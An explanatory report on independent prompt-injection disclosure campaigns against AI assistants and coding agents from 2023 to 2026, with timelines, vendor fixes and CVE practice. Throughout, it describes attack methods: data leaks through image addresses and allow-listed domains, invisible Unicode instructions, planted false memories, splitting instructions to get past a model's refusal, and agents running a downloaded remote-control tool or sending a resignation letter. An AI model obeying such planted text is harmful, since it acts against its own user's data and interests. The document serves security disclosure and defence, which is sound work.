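# Independent disclosure campaigns on prompt injection across AI assistants, 2025 to 2026

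## What prompt injection is and how a disclosure campaign works

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants and a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. It affects chatbots, coding assistants and web browsers with built-in AI because they all routinely pass outside text to a language model. Since August 2025, independent researchers and small security companies have published prompt injection flaws in disclosure campaigns, which are planned series or joint releases that cover several products. The best known are the Month of AI Bugs, which the researcher Johann Rehberger ran in August 2025, and the findings that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, vendors have made their own claims about how well their products resist attack.

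### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about garden sheds, and the page's owner has included a sentence asking any AI system that reads it to answer in rhyme. If the summary comes back in rhyme, the assistant has followed an instruction from a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection because the stranger put the instruction in content the assistant read for its task, rather than typing it into the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a less innocent example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him.

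The weakness comes from how the software presents text to the model. An application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into a single prompt. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes everything as being glued into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The model predicts each next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that calculation marks the request as an instruction and the page as data.

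Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into a web page field meant for a name or a search term, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never treat the text as a command. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, named it after SQL injection. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A language model has no separate channel for commands, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. MITRE, the American non-profit behind a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the fault as a product constructing its prompts in a way that causes the model to confuse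 outside input with the developer's directives. Under that definition, better prompt construction could fix the problem, which David C doubts.

Developers can still lower the odds of a successful attack by marking outside text as data, training the model to give the developer's instructions priority, or scanning incoming text for known attacks. Scanning for known phrases is the weakest of these measures, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. The same text may also fail once and succeed on the next attempt, because models do not give identical answers each time. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security non-profit OWASP, still called the problem unsolved, as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

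Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while an injection makes the assistant act against its user's interests. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

### Agents, tools and stolen data

Prompt injection can do more damage when the assistant can act. An agent is an AI assistant that acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent mode that clicks and types in the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated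 testing found. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

Vendors commonly restrict tools with approval prompts, which ask the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. For example, OpenAI designs its agents to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. To spare the user from confirming every step, many products also keep an allow-list of commands, sites or tools that the agent may use without asking. Fogel described attacks that were easier to carry out because the commands they needed were already on the allow-list.

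Many of the published attacks are designed for exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request is enough, even one that only loads an image, because the request itself can carry the stolen data.

A zero-click attack needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* page defines the term as "no user interaction", while The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes the same research as needing little or none. The looser sense is useful for cases like the attack on Atlas, where the victim made a routine request that had nothing to do with the attacker.

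Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let such an attack steal data: the system has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. An assistant that can read and send a user's email meets all three by itself, since anyone can write to the inbox. Willison advises users to avoid the combination. By June 2025 he had collected dozens of these leaks, and the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data left. After such a fix, the model can still follow other planted instructions.

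The trifecta is limited as a safety test. It covers data theft but not other harms, such as an agent deleting files on a stranger's instruction. Fogel called it a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, and added that researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the three properties.

### Deadlines and CVE numbers

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, often 90 days. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, uses a 90-day deadline. If the vendor ships a fix within the 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users have time to install it. If the vendor commits to a fix within two weeks after the deadline, the team may wait that long. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. When a vendor declines to fix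 a flaw, the team publishes the details along with its assessment of the vendor's response.

The deadline exists because Google's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, Project Zero had handled 2,131 flaws under the 90-day policy and published 95 of them before users had a patch. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers (2025) is closer to the older arrangement. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw private until a sufficient mitigation is in place, and only then works out a date with them.

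Publishing a flaw before it is fixed might help attackers. Project Zero answers that its reports usually describe one link in a longer chain, and that turning the link into a working attack takes skill and time. This defence is weaker for prompt injection. Project Zero grants that attackers prefer design flaws and logic bugs, which need little further work, and an injection may need even less. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after the launch of Atlas, researchers steered its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. The better argument for publishing is that it lets users protect themselves, for instance by cutting off an agent's access to their accounts. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) says that Rehberger gives a similar reason in several posts, and notes an "alarming" number of flaws still unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison's impression was that vendors had mostly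 left alone the flaws whose repair would have made the tool much less useful.

Some of these flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies a recognised vulnerability in a public catalogue. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the authorised organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. A number means that such an organisation saw reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and that someone has made the flaw public or is expected to. The rules call for a number whether or not a fix exists, and CVE Program guidance asks for one "regardless of severity level". A number also does not show that the researcher warned the vendor, since the programme requires no particular disclosure policy. Anyone may dispute an entry, and the organisation that issued it may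 later reject it.

The absence of a number is even less informative. OpenAI generally assigns none to server-side issues, meaning faults in software running on its own machines, so a serious flaw in a hosted chatbot can be fixed without ever appearing in the catalogue. The 2026 rules, which took effect nine months after OpenAI published its policy, forbid basing the decision solely on the type of technology, and they list cloud services and AI among their examples. It is debatable whether OpenAI's practice complies. The rules also advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, so a researcher who gets an injection past a vendor's filter may have a working attack but receive no number for it.

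People have debated how far the catalogue should cover AI. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record a draft playbook in October of that year on when issues such as prompt injection should get a CVE number. The working group that wrote it held that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The chip maker NVIDIA argued something similar in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. As a result, CVE counts are misleading for comparing vendors. A company whose coding tool runs on customers' machines will tend to receive more CVE numbers than one that hosts a chatbot with the same faults.

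### Three designs for a campaign

The Month of AI Bugs is a series by one researcher, Rehberger, who planned more than 20 posts on many products, most of them on coding agents. Each post describes whatever flaw he found in that product, so the attacks differ. A series like this is good evidence that flaws are widespread, but it is a weak basis for judging one vendor worse than another because no two products faced the same test.

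In another kind of campaign, one team presents flaws in several vendors' products together. Zenity did this at Black Hat in August 2025 with AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on enterprise assistants including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Salesforce Einstein. Presenting the flaws on one date under one name attracts far more attention than separate bulletins would, but the audience sees only the products and successful attacks that the team chose to include.

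A campaign can also test one technique on every product of a kind. Zenity's 2026 research, PleaseFix, tested agentic browsers, meaning browsers or browser extensions whose built-in agent acts in the user's logged-in accounts. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge among those affected. This kind of campaign comes closest to a comparison, because it uses the same basic attack on each product. The comparison still depends heavily on how much the team adapted the attack to each browser and how many tries it needed. Zenity also promised, in the abstract in its *Black Hat USA* programme, to report which defences held, which is at least as useful to a buyer as the list of failures.

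In these campaigns, "coordinated" can describe the release, when several reports appear on one day or to one timetable, or the contact with vendors, who hear of the flaws before the public does. Rehberger's series was coordinated in both senses. According to the announcement on his blog, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he had reported the flaws privately, and the posts then followed a near-daily schedule. But a team could also publish a dozen reports on the same morning without warning any vendor. Even with warning, a common timetable suits some vendors better than others. Some of those Rehberger contacted had fixed their flaws within days, while others ignored him for months, and a few stopped replying.

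### Who the researchers are and what they stand to gain

Rehberger publishes independently on his own blog. He wrote that he hoped the series would help readers "cut through AI marketing claims" and raise the standard of security in AI products. He probably benefits through reputation, since he also advertised three conference appearances in the announcement, including a keynote. Any researcher in the field can also earn money from bounties, which he noted many companies pay for reports of flaws.

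Zenity has a more direct commercial interest. According to a Zenity press release, the company sells a platform that monitors and restricts AI agents, and Zenity Labs is its research division. In its recap of Black Hat 2026, Zenity announced the full scope of PleaseFix alongside a $125 million funding round. LayerX, which disclosed a flaw in Atlas in October 2025, is also a cybersecurity firm, according to IndiaNIC, and Fogel works for another, Pillar Security. Brave makes a web browser and competes with the companies it criticises. Fortune reported that Brave had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and published research warning that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable to attacks such as indirect prompt injection.

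A commercial interest doesn't make a demonstration false, and the vendor can usually check whether an attack works. The interest does affect which products a team chooses to test, the names it coins for headlines, and the remedy it offers. For example, a firm that sells monitoring for agents has a financial reason to conclude that agents need it.

Agreement among the independent sources is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they are a small, connected group. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions that fed into his post, Willison has publicised Rehberger's findings, and Rehberger has built on Willison's terminology.

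### What vendors claim

A robustness claim is a vendor's public statement, with or without a number, about how well its product resists prompt injection. The most precise claims give a measured attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a defined test that achieve the attacker's goal. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 5 per cent. The rate depends on the test as well as the product, including which attacks were used, which safeguards were switched on, and whether the attacker could learn from failure and try again.

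An attack that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. In practice they are only roughly independent. This sort of arithmetic supports Willison, who dismissed sellers of add-on filters who claim to catch "95% of attacks", writing that 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security.

Other claims describe safeguards but give no attack success rate. When Atlas came out, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, listed systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns quickly. Fortune (2025) also described a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep the user alert on sensitive sites. Readers can check whether such features exist and what they block, but a feature's existence doesn't show how often attacks succeed.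 The description of a safeguard can also be accurate even if an attack gets past it.

Vendors also admit that the problem is unsolved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The same post described its automated attacker and a newly trained model for Atlas, but gave no success rate. The security technologist Bruce Schneier was blunter in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." A vendor's admission that the problem is unsolved is compatible with almost any failure rate, so another working attack cannot contradict it, and customers who read it still do not know whether the agent fails once in ten attempts or once in a million.

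## Before August 2025: the same leaks found in one assistant after another

Security researchers were running "months of bugs" long before AI assistants existed. In July 2006 HD Moore, who created the hacking toolkit Metasploit, published one web browser flaw a day under the name Month of Browser Bugs. He listed 25 flaws in Microsoft's Internet Explorer and six in four other browsers.

Moore had found the flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed an application altered data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. According to The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006), he first warned software makers that attackers could use the same tools, then decided to publish because their response seemed slow. CIO's *After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs* reported that his demonstrations left out the details an attacker would need to run code on a victim's machine. Microsoft had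 seen the flaws in advance but still objected, saying everyone was better off when researchers reported directly to the vendor. A Russian attacker also complained, because Moore had exposed a flaw the attacker was exploiting.

In *A Month of Browser Bugs* (2006), Bruce Schneier took the tally of browser bugs as a sign that coding standards were poor everywhere. He agreed with a reader's suggestion that researchers had looked harder at Internet Explorer because more people used it, and said the figures could not show that one browser was safer than another. He also had some sympathy for Eric Rescorla's argument that hunting for new holes is a waste of time, because so many remain that finding more hardly makes the software safer.

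### From browsers to Apple and PHP

A researcher known only as LMH followed with a Month of Kernel Bugs in November 2006, on flaws in the core of operating systems. According to Higgins in *Month of Kernel Bugs to Come*, LMH started the project out of frustration after trying to work with the Linux company Red Hat. In January 2007, LMH and Kevin Finisterre ran a Month of Apple Bugs without warning Apple. Finisterre complained in *Month of Bugs Targets Apple* (Naraine, 2007) that Apple had had one of his earlier reports for more than three months. Naraine also cited a Washington Post study that found Apple took about 91 days on average to patch flaws that could let an attacker run code.

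Most of the criticism was about the lack of advance warning to Apple. Thomas Ptacek, a researcher at a security-testing company, agreed that Apple was slow but thought the project made Apple look like the victim. Gus Mueller, a Mac developer, said in *Mac OS X Developers Watch Month of Apple Bugs* (Turner, 2007) that he would have given Apple four to six weeks. On the Securosis blog, the analyst Rich Mogull contrasted Moore's restrained demonstrations with LMH's, some of which seemed likely to include working attack code. Seltzer (2007) added in *The Month of Selfish Publicity Hogging* that most of the bugs had no real consequence for ordinary people, though he conceded that the campaigns had caused few real crises. Mark Loveless, a veteran researcher, defended the format and predicted that it would push Apple to change, as earlier pressure had changed Microsoft.

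In March 2007 Stefan Esser applied the month-of-bugs format to PHP, a programming language for web pages. *Month of PHP Bugs Begins* (Prince, 2007) reported that he had founded PHP's security response team and then left it, accusing the PHP Group of fixing problems too slowly. Esser published 41 flaws, some of which he had given to the developers in advance. He told Dahdah, in *Esser vindicated by PHP bug project*, that the results proved PHP's developers reintroduced old bugs or never fixed them correctly.

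Rehberger wrote in his 2025 announcement on Embrace The Red that he first thought of a "Month of AI Bugs" a little over two years earlier, when OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. Plugins connected the chatbot to outside websites and services, and he saw many vulnerable ones appear almost overnight. He did not name any of the earlier series as his model. His series shares their "Month of" title and near-daily schedule, but he warned the vendors first, as most critics of the Apple series had wanted. Between 2023 and 2025 he published flaws one at a time, and two of them kept appearing in new products.

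### Images that carry data out

Chat assistants often write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes the image's web address and the chat window fetches the image from there. An attacker who has planted instructions in a web page or document can get the model to write an address on the attacker's server with private data added to the end. When the chat window requests the image, it sends that data to the attacker. The image can be a single pixel, so the user may notice nothing. Although the attacker has to fool the model, the design error is in the chat window, which contacts any address the model writes.

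Roman Samoilenko found this leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. Samoilenko's version needed the user to paste in text copied from a hostile website (Willison 2023). Rehberger showed in *ChatGPT Plugins* that plugins removed that step, because a plugin could fetch the hostile text itself. The text could then make ChatGPT call a second plugin, which in his example searched for flights. OpenAI told him that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

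Microsoft learned of the same flaw in Bing Chat at almost the same time and fixed it. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the company introduced a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load images. The browser enforces the list, so it holds even when an attacker has manipulated the model. This is a hard boundary, meaning one that software enforces whatever the model does, as opposed to a soft boundary, which depends on the model behaving correctly.

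A hard boundary can still leak data if it allows addresses that attackers can use. Google already had a content security policy for its chatbot Bard when it connected Bard to users' email and documents in 2023. The policy allowed any address under google.com, where anyone can run a small script. In *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger described using such a script to collect a user's chat history. The malicious instructions were in a Google Doc, which an attacker could share with the victim unasked. Writer, a company that sells AI writing tools to businesses, made a similar mistake by allowing every address on a commercial hosting service. When the researcher Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor reported this, the company replied that it did not consider the flaw a security issue. Willison noted that the leak appeared to have been fixed about two weeks later.

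Other vendors changed what the chat window would display:

- Google's Vertex AI stopped turning links and images into live web content, which Rehberger thought was probably the best possible fix (*Google Cloud Vertex AI*).
- GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, stopped displaying Markdown images (*GitHub Copilot Chat*).
- Microsoft's Azure AI Playground put a space into the image notation so that it no longer worked (*Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*).
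- Anthropic's Claude began asking the user to click before it showed an image (*Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*).

OpenAI released a fix in December 2023, a day after Rehberger showed the leak again in a live demonstration. The fix was weaker than a fixed list of allowed sites. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website sent the address to an OpenAI server, which checked whether it was safe using rules that OpenAI did not publish. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger reported that he tried 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. An attacker could therefore still extract some data one character at a time, though slowly and with a greater risk of discovery. ChatGPT's iPhone app lacked the check.

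The dates below come from Rehberger's posts, except those for Writer and for the NotebookLM fix, which Willison recorded. NotebookLM is Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded documents.

| Product | Report to vendor | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partial | over 250 |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 |
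| Azure AI Playground | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 |
| Vertex AI | 30 August 2023 | by 19 October 2023 | 50 at most |
| Bard | 19 September 2023 | by 19 October 2023 | 30 at most |
| Writer | 29 November 2023 | by 18 December 2023 | 19 at most |
| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | 18 April 2024 | 136 |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 108 |

Six of the nine fixes came within 90 days, so most vendors could fix this leak quickly once they decided to. The NotebookLM case is the best evidence here that publication speeds up a fix. Rehberger published *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* 132 days after reporting the flaw to Google, which had confirmed it but not fixed it. The product team then contacted him, and the fix followed within days.

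Fixing the leak in one product did not protect new ones, even within the same company. Google had fixed it in Bard, Vertex AI and NotebookLM by April 2024, and in August Rehberger found it in Google AI Studio. That month he also described a variant for workplace chat services such as Slack, where a chatbot could leak data just by posting a link, because the service fetches a preview of every link posted. In October 2024 Willison described a paper whose attack had worked on Mistral's Le Chat through the same image leak, which Mistral had since patched. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, an attack that got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a web address. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak received a CVE number, and Microsoft had released a fix by June.

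In August 2025 Rehberger published a way to bypass ChatGPT's address check, showing that an old fix could also fail. That October the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) collected press reports of a flaw, by then fixed, that had let private code leak from GitHub Copilot Chat through images.

### Text that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation. Software that does not recognise them should display nothing. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* offers a file with the blog's name written in tag characters between square brackets. Most browsers show only the brackets. Some readers saw gibberish instead, because their computers had misread the file's encoding. The blogger Mark Liberman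 thought gibberish would be safer to display.

Language models can read these invisible characters, apparently because their training data contained some. In January 2024 Riley Goodside posted an ordinary-looking passage containing a hidden instruction, and ChatGPT followed the instruction and generated an image. Rehberger pointed out in *ASCII Smuggler Tool* that this weakens human review, since a person may approve a text and pass it on without seeing the hidden part. Models can also write invisible characters, so attackers can use them to conceal leaked data in a model's output.

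Rehberger used it that way against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions about a company's emails and files. The attack began with instructions planted in an email or shared document. When the user asked Copilot about that email or document, Copilot searched for other emails without asking permission, then produced a harmless-looking link with their contents hidden in the address. The user still had to click the link for the data to leak. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) reported that the stolen data could include one-time login codes.

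Microsoft initially misjudged the flaw, closing the case as low severity a day after Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024. He objected that the flaw would matter more as part of a longer attack, got no reply, and in February sent Microsoft a demonstration that stole sales figures. Microsoft then opened a case and in April asked for time until the end of May. Rehberger agreed not to present the attack at a conference that month. By July the attack no longer worked, and he published in August with Microsoft's consent. He wrote in *Microsoft Copilot* that links had stopped appearing in Copilot's answers, but that Microsoft would not explain the fix and Copilot still followed planted instructions.

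Removing tag characters from everything the model reads and writes is simple, and by early 2025 a few vendors did it for all software that used their models. But filtering only tags is not enough. The programmer Paul Butler showed that another set of invisible characters could carry data, and in *Sneaky Bits* Rehberger encoded arbitrary text with just two invisible characters, one for 0 and one for 1. These schemes are less dangerous than tags because the model usually needs instructions for decoding them, though Rehberger expected more capable models to decode them more reliably. Tags still worked on Google's coding agent Jules in August 2025.

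### False memories, hostile programs and bad advice

An attack normally ends with the conversation it targets, but ChatGPT's memory feature let attacks persist by storing notes about the user and supplying them to the model in later conversations. In May 2024 Rehberger showed that a document, an image or a web page could make ChatGPT store false notes. OpenAI closed his report, treating the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In September he combined false memories with the image leak in ChatGPT's Mac app, which lacked the address check. After one visit to a hostile page, a planted memory made the assistant send all later messages to his server. OpenAI then blocked the image route in the app, but untrusted content could still plant memories.

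In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Computer Use, which lets Claude look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. Rehberger led it to a web page that offered a "support tool". Claude downloaded the file and ran it, which put the computer under his remote control. Willison recalled the attack in August 2025, when the same trick worked on the coding agent OpenHands. Blocking images would not have helped, because the agent was meant to run programs. Anthropic had advised developers to run Computer Use on an isolated machine, which limits the damage but does not stop the attack.

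At Black Hat in August 2024, Michael Bargury of Zenity showed that an outsider could change how Microsoft Copilot answered an employee's routine questions by sending the employee an email. Copilot might pass on a phishing link when asked to summarise the inbox, or give the attacker's bank details when asked for a supplier's. The bank-details attack works without any data leaving the company, so blocking the usual routes for data theft doesn't stop it. The employee still has to make the payment, but the bad advice comes from a tool the employer has told them to use. A year later, his team's *Pwn the Enterprise* reported that the attacks still worked on Copilot and also worked on Google's Gemini.

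### What vendors said protected users

Vendors' early safeguards relied heavily on the user. Rehberger described the notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect as the vendors' mitigation for answers an attacker might have altered. OpenAI recommended keeping a human in the loop, but Rehberger found that ChatGPT users had little or no control once they had switched on a plugin. Neither measure does much against invisible text or a plausible but wrong account number.

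Vendors also said they were training models to resist attacks. After the security company HiddenLayer reported that an attacker could use a shared document to take control of Gemini, Google told SC Media that it regularly attacked its own models and trained them against prompt injection, but it gave no success rate.

OpenAI published more detail in April 2024 in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues, 2024), which ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text that arrives through tools. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, by then an older model, to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. They tested it on public and newly written attacks, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and attempts to extract the developer's instructions. The trained model resisted attacks much better, even some types left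 out of its training. This is still a soft boundary, and Wallace and colleagues conceded that powerful attacks would probably still succeed. OpenAI applied the method in GPT-4o mini, released that July.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a Microsoft paper by Hines, Lopez, Hall and colleagues (2024), compared three ways to help a model recognise outside text: putting markers at the start and end of the text, inserting a special character throughout it, and converting it into a code that the model can read. Each method also instructed the model not to obey anything in the marked text. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, the attack success rate fell from above 50 per cent to below 2 per cent. Start and end markers were the weakest option, since an attacker who knows them can imitate them.

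In the Microsoft experiments, the model summarised documents and answered questions about them, and the planted instruction asked it to output a particular word. This tests whether the model follows a third party's instructions, which was the first step in all the attacks on Copilot. But the experiments used a prepared set of attacks, whereas Rehberger could change his wording each time and needed ten attempts to get his instructions for Bard right.

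## August 2025: the Month of AI Bugs and how data leaked from the tools it tested

By August 2025, Rehberger had spent more than two years finding the image leak and invisible instructions in one product after another. In the Month of AI Bugs, he looked for these and newer flaws, mainly in coding agents. These agents read a developer's files, write code and run commands, so an attacker who misleads one may reach passwords and private code.

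He published 29 posts, listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. Twenty-seven cover 15 named products. Another covers deep research agents, which search the web at length to compile an answer, and the last demonstrates an experimental AI virus called AgentHopper.

Rehberger mainly wanted to raise awareness of flaws in agents, according to Embrace The Red. He wrote on the series' website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that he also wanted to publicise cases in which vendors did not respond, "to encourage accountability and timely action". He wanted vendors to assess reports and fix flaws faster, because attackers now had AI tools too.

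### How Rehberger tested the tools

He usually began by getting the agent to reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the model and describes the agent's tools. He then looked for a tool that could send data out or run a command without the user's approval. For Anthropic's Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), he searched each program's code for commands that needed no approval, then asked an AI model which of them an attacker could abuse. For Claude Code's commands, he asked Claude Code itself.

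To demonstrate a flaw, he typically planted instructions in a source code comment or a GitHub issue (a problem report attached to a software project). He then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as explaining the file or investigating the issue. Some demonstrations opened the calculator on his own machine to prove that the agent would run a command. Others sent test data to a server he controlled. He paid for some of the access himself, including $500 for a month of Devin, Cognition's coding agent (*I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*).

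The models sometimes refused. *AI Kill Chain in Action* explains that Devin would not at first put its files on the open internet, so Rehberger split the instructions between two web pages to make their purpose less obvious. Claude Code and Amazon Q refused to contact services that security testers commonly use, but contacted Rehberger's own domain. Their training had apparently taught them to recognise the addresses of those services rather than the more general act of sending a secret to a stranger.

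He reported most of the flaws privately between April and July 2025. He contacted Cognition on 6 April, Google in May, and AWS in July. He tested AWS's coding tool Kiro and reported its flaws on the day it was released. OpenAI had known about the ChatGPT flaw since October 2024.

### Fifteen products and their fixes

The table lists a product as fixed if Rehberger considered the flaws he described fixed when he published, or shortly afterwards for GitHub Copilot. The times run from his report to the fix, or to publication if there was no fix.

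| Product | Posts | Flaws demonstrated | CVE number, if known | Fixed at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 | Leak through images from a trusted site | | No fix confirmed, about 10 months |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1 | Remote control through a trusted site | | No, OpenAI closed the report |
| Filesystem server (Anthropic) | 1 | Access to folders the user had not permitted | | Yes |
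| Cursor | 1 | Leak through images in diagrams | CVE-2025-54132 | Yes, 29 days |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 3 | Command execution, image leak, invisible text | | Yes, one flaw within days |
| Devin (Cognition) | 3 | Command execution, leaks by several routes, files exposed to the internet | | No, over 120 days |
| OpenHands (All-Hands AI) | 2 | Leaks through images and browsing, command execution | | No |
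| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1 | Leak through network lookups | CVE-2025-55284 | Yes, 11 days |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 1 | Command execution | CVE-2025-53773 | Yes |
| Jules (Google) | 3 | Leaks through images and browsing, remote control, invisible text | | No, about 3 months |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 3 | Leak through network lookups, command execution, invisible text | None issued | Yes, 13 to 34 days |
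| Windsurf | 4 | Data leaks, false memories, invisible text, weak controls on outside tools | | Not counted |
| Manus | 1 | Internal code server exposed to the internet | | Not counted |
| Kiro (AWS) | 1 | Command execution | None issued | Yes, within 21 days |
| Cline | 1 | Data leak | | Not counted |

Seven of the 12 products counted had fixes. Eleven posts described fixed flaws and 10 described unfixed ones. These counts leave out Windsurf, Manus and Cline because the wrap-up gives only the titles of the posts about them, and the titles do not show whether the vendors had fixed anything. They also leave out the posts on deep research agents and AgentHopper because those posts are not about a single product.

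A few products with partial fixes could be counted as either fixed or unfixed. OpenAI had changed part of ChatGPT's address check by August, but it did not tell Rehberger whether the leak was closed, so ChatGPT counts as unfixed. Devin also counts as unfixed, although Cognition had apparently closed one of several routes by which data could leave. Kiro counts as fixed because Rehberger accepted AWS's repair, although it did not cover every mode of the product. The classification is least certain for OpenHands and Jules, which count as unfixed because Rehberger wrote about their flaws in the present tense and, for OpenHands, suggested changes the vendor could still make.

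Anthropic's filesystem server lets an AI application read and edit files in folders the user has chosen. It checked only whether a file's location began with the same characters as a permitted folder, so a user who allowed access to a folder called "data" also allowed access to its neighbour "data-archived". This flaw was not a prompt injection, and in *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, Rehberger called it a classic security bug. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had already reported it.

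### Trusted sites where anyone can rent space

Since December 2023, OpenAI had tried to stop ChatGPT from leaking data through image requests by checking the image addresses. The check approved addresses under Microsoft's windows.net domain, but anyone can rent storage there through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and read a log of incoming requests. In *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger showed that a PDF with planted instructions could make ChatGPT request an image from his rented storage, with the user's private data in the address.

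More data was at risk than in 2023 because ChatGPT had since begun to add details of the user's recent conversations to the prompt. An attacker could therefore steal material from chats that ended before the attack. Rehberger left the exact wording of his instructions out of the post because OpenAI had not confirmed a fix.

The design error is to assume that a domain's owner controls everything on it. Microsoft owns windows.net, but its customers control many of the subdomains. Google had made the same mistake with Bard in 2023.

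OpenAI repeated the error in Codex, a coding agent that runs on OpenAI's machines. When the company added internet access in June 2025, it left the access off by default and let users set an allow-list of domains, which Willison thought sensible. The weak point was a ready-made list called Common Dependencies, meant to cover sites where developers often download software. According to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, the list had 71 domains, including azure.com. Azure customers can give a rented computer an address ending in azure.com, and Rehberger used such an address to take remote control of the machine Codex was working on.

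OpenAI closed his report as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived, though its documentation warned users about the risks of internet access and invited feedback on the ready-made list. The list still included azure.com in September 2026. The security firm PromptArmor described attacks through the list as "still viable today" in a guide that was online in May 2026. OpenAI also advises users to limit Codex to request types that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to read a page can still carry stolen data in its address.

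Later cases involved other trusted domains. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT's check approved bing.com. Attackers could disguise a link to their own site as one of Bing's advertising links, which start with that domain. Claude Code approved any page on huggingface.co, where anyone can publish an AI model, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*. The affected versions run from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163. That range includes the June 2025 release in which Anthropic fixed the flaw Rehberger had reported, so data could still leak from Claude Code after that fix.

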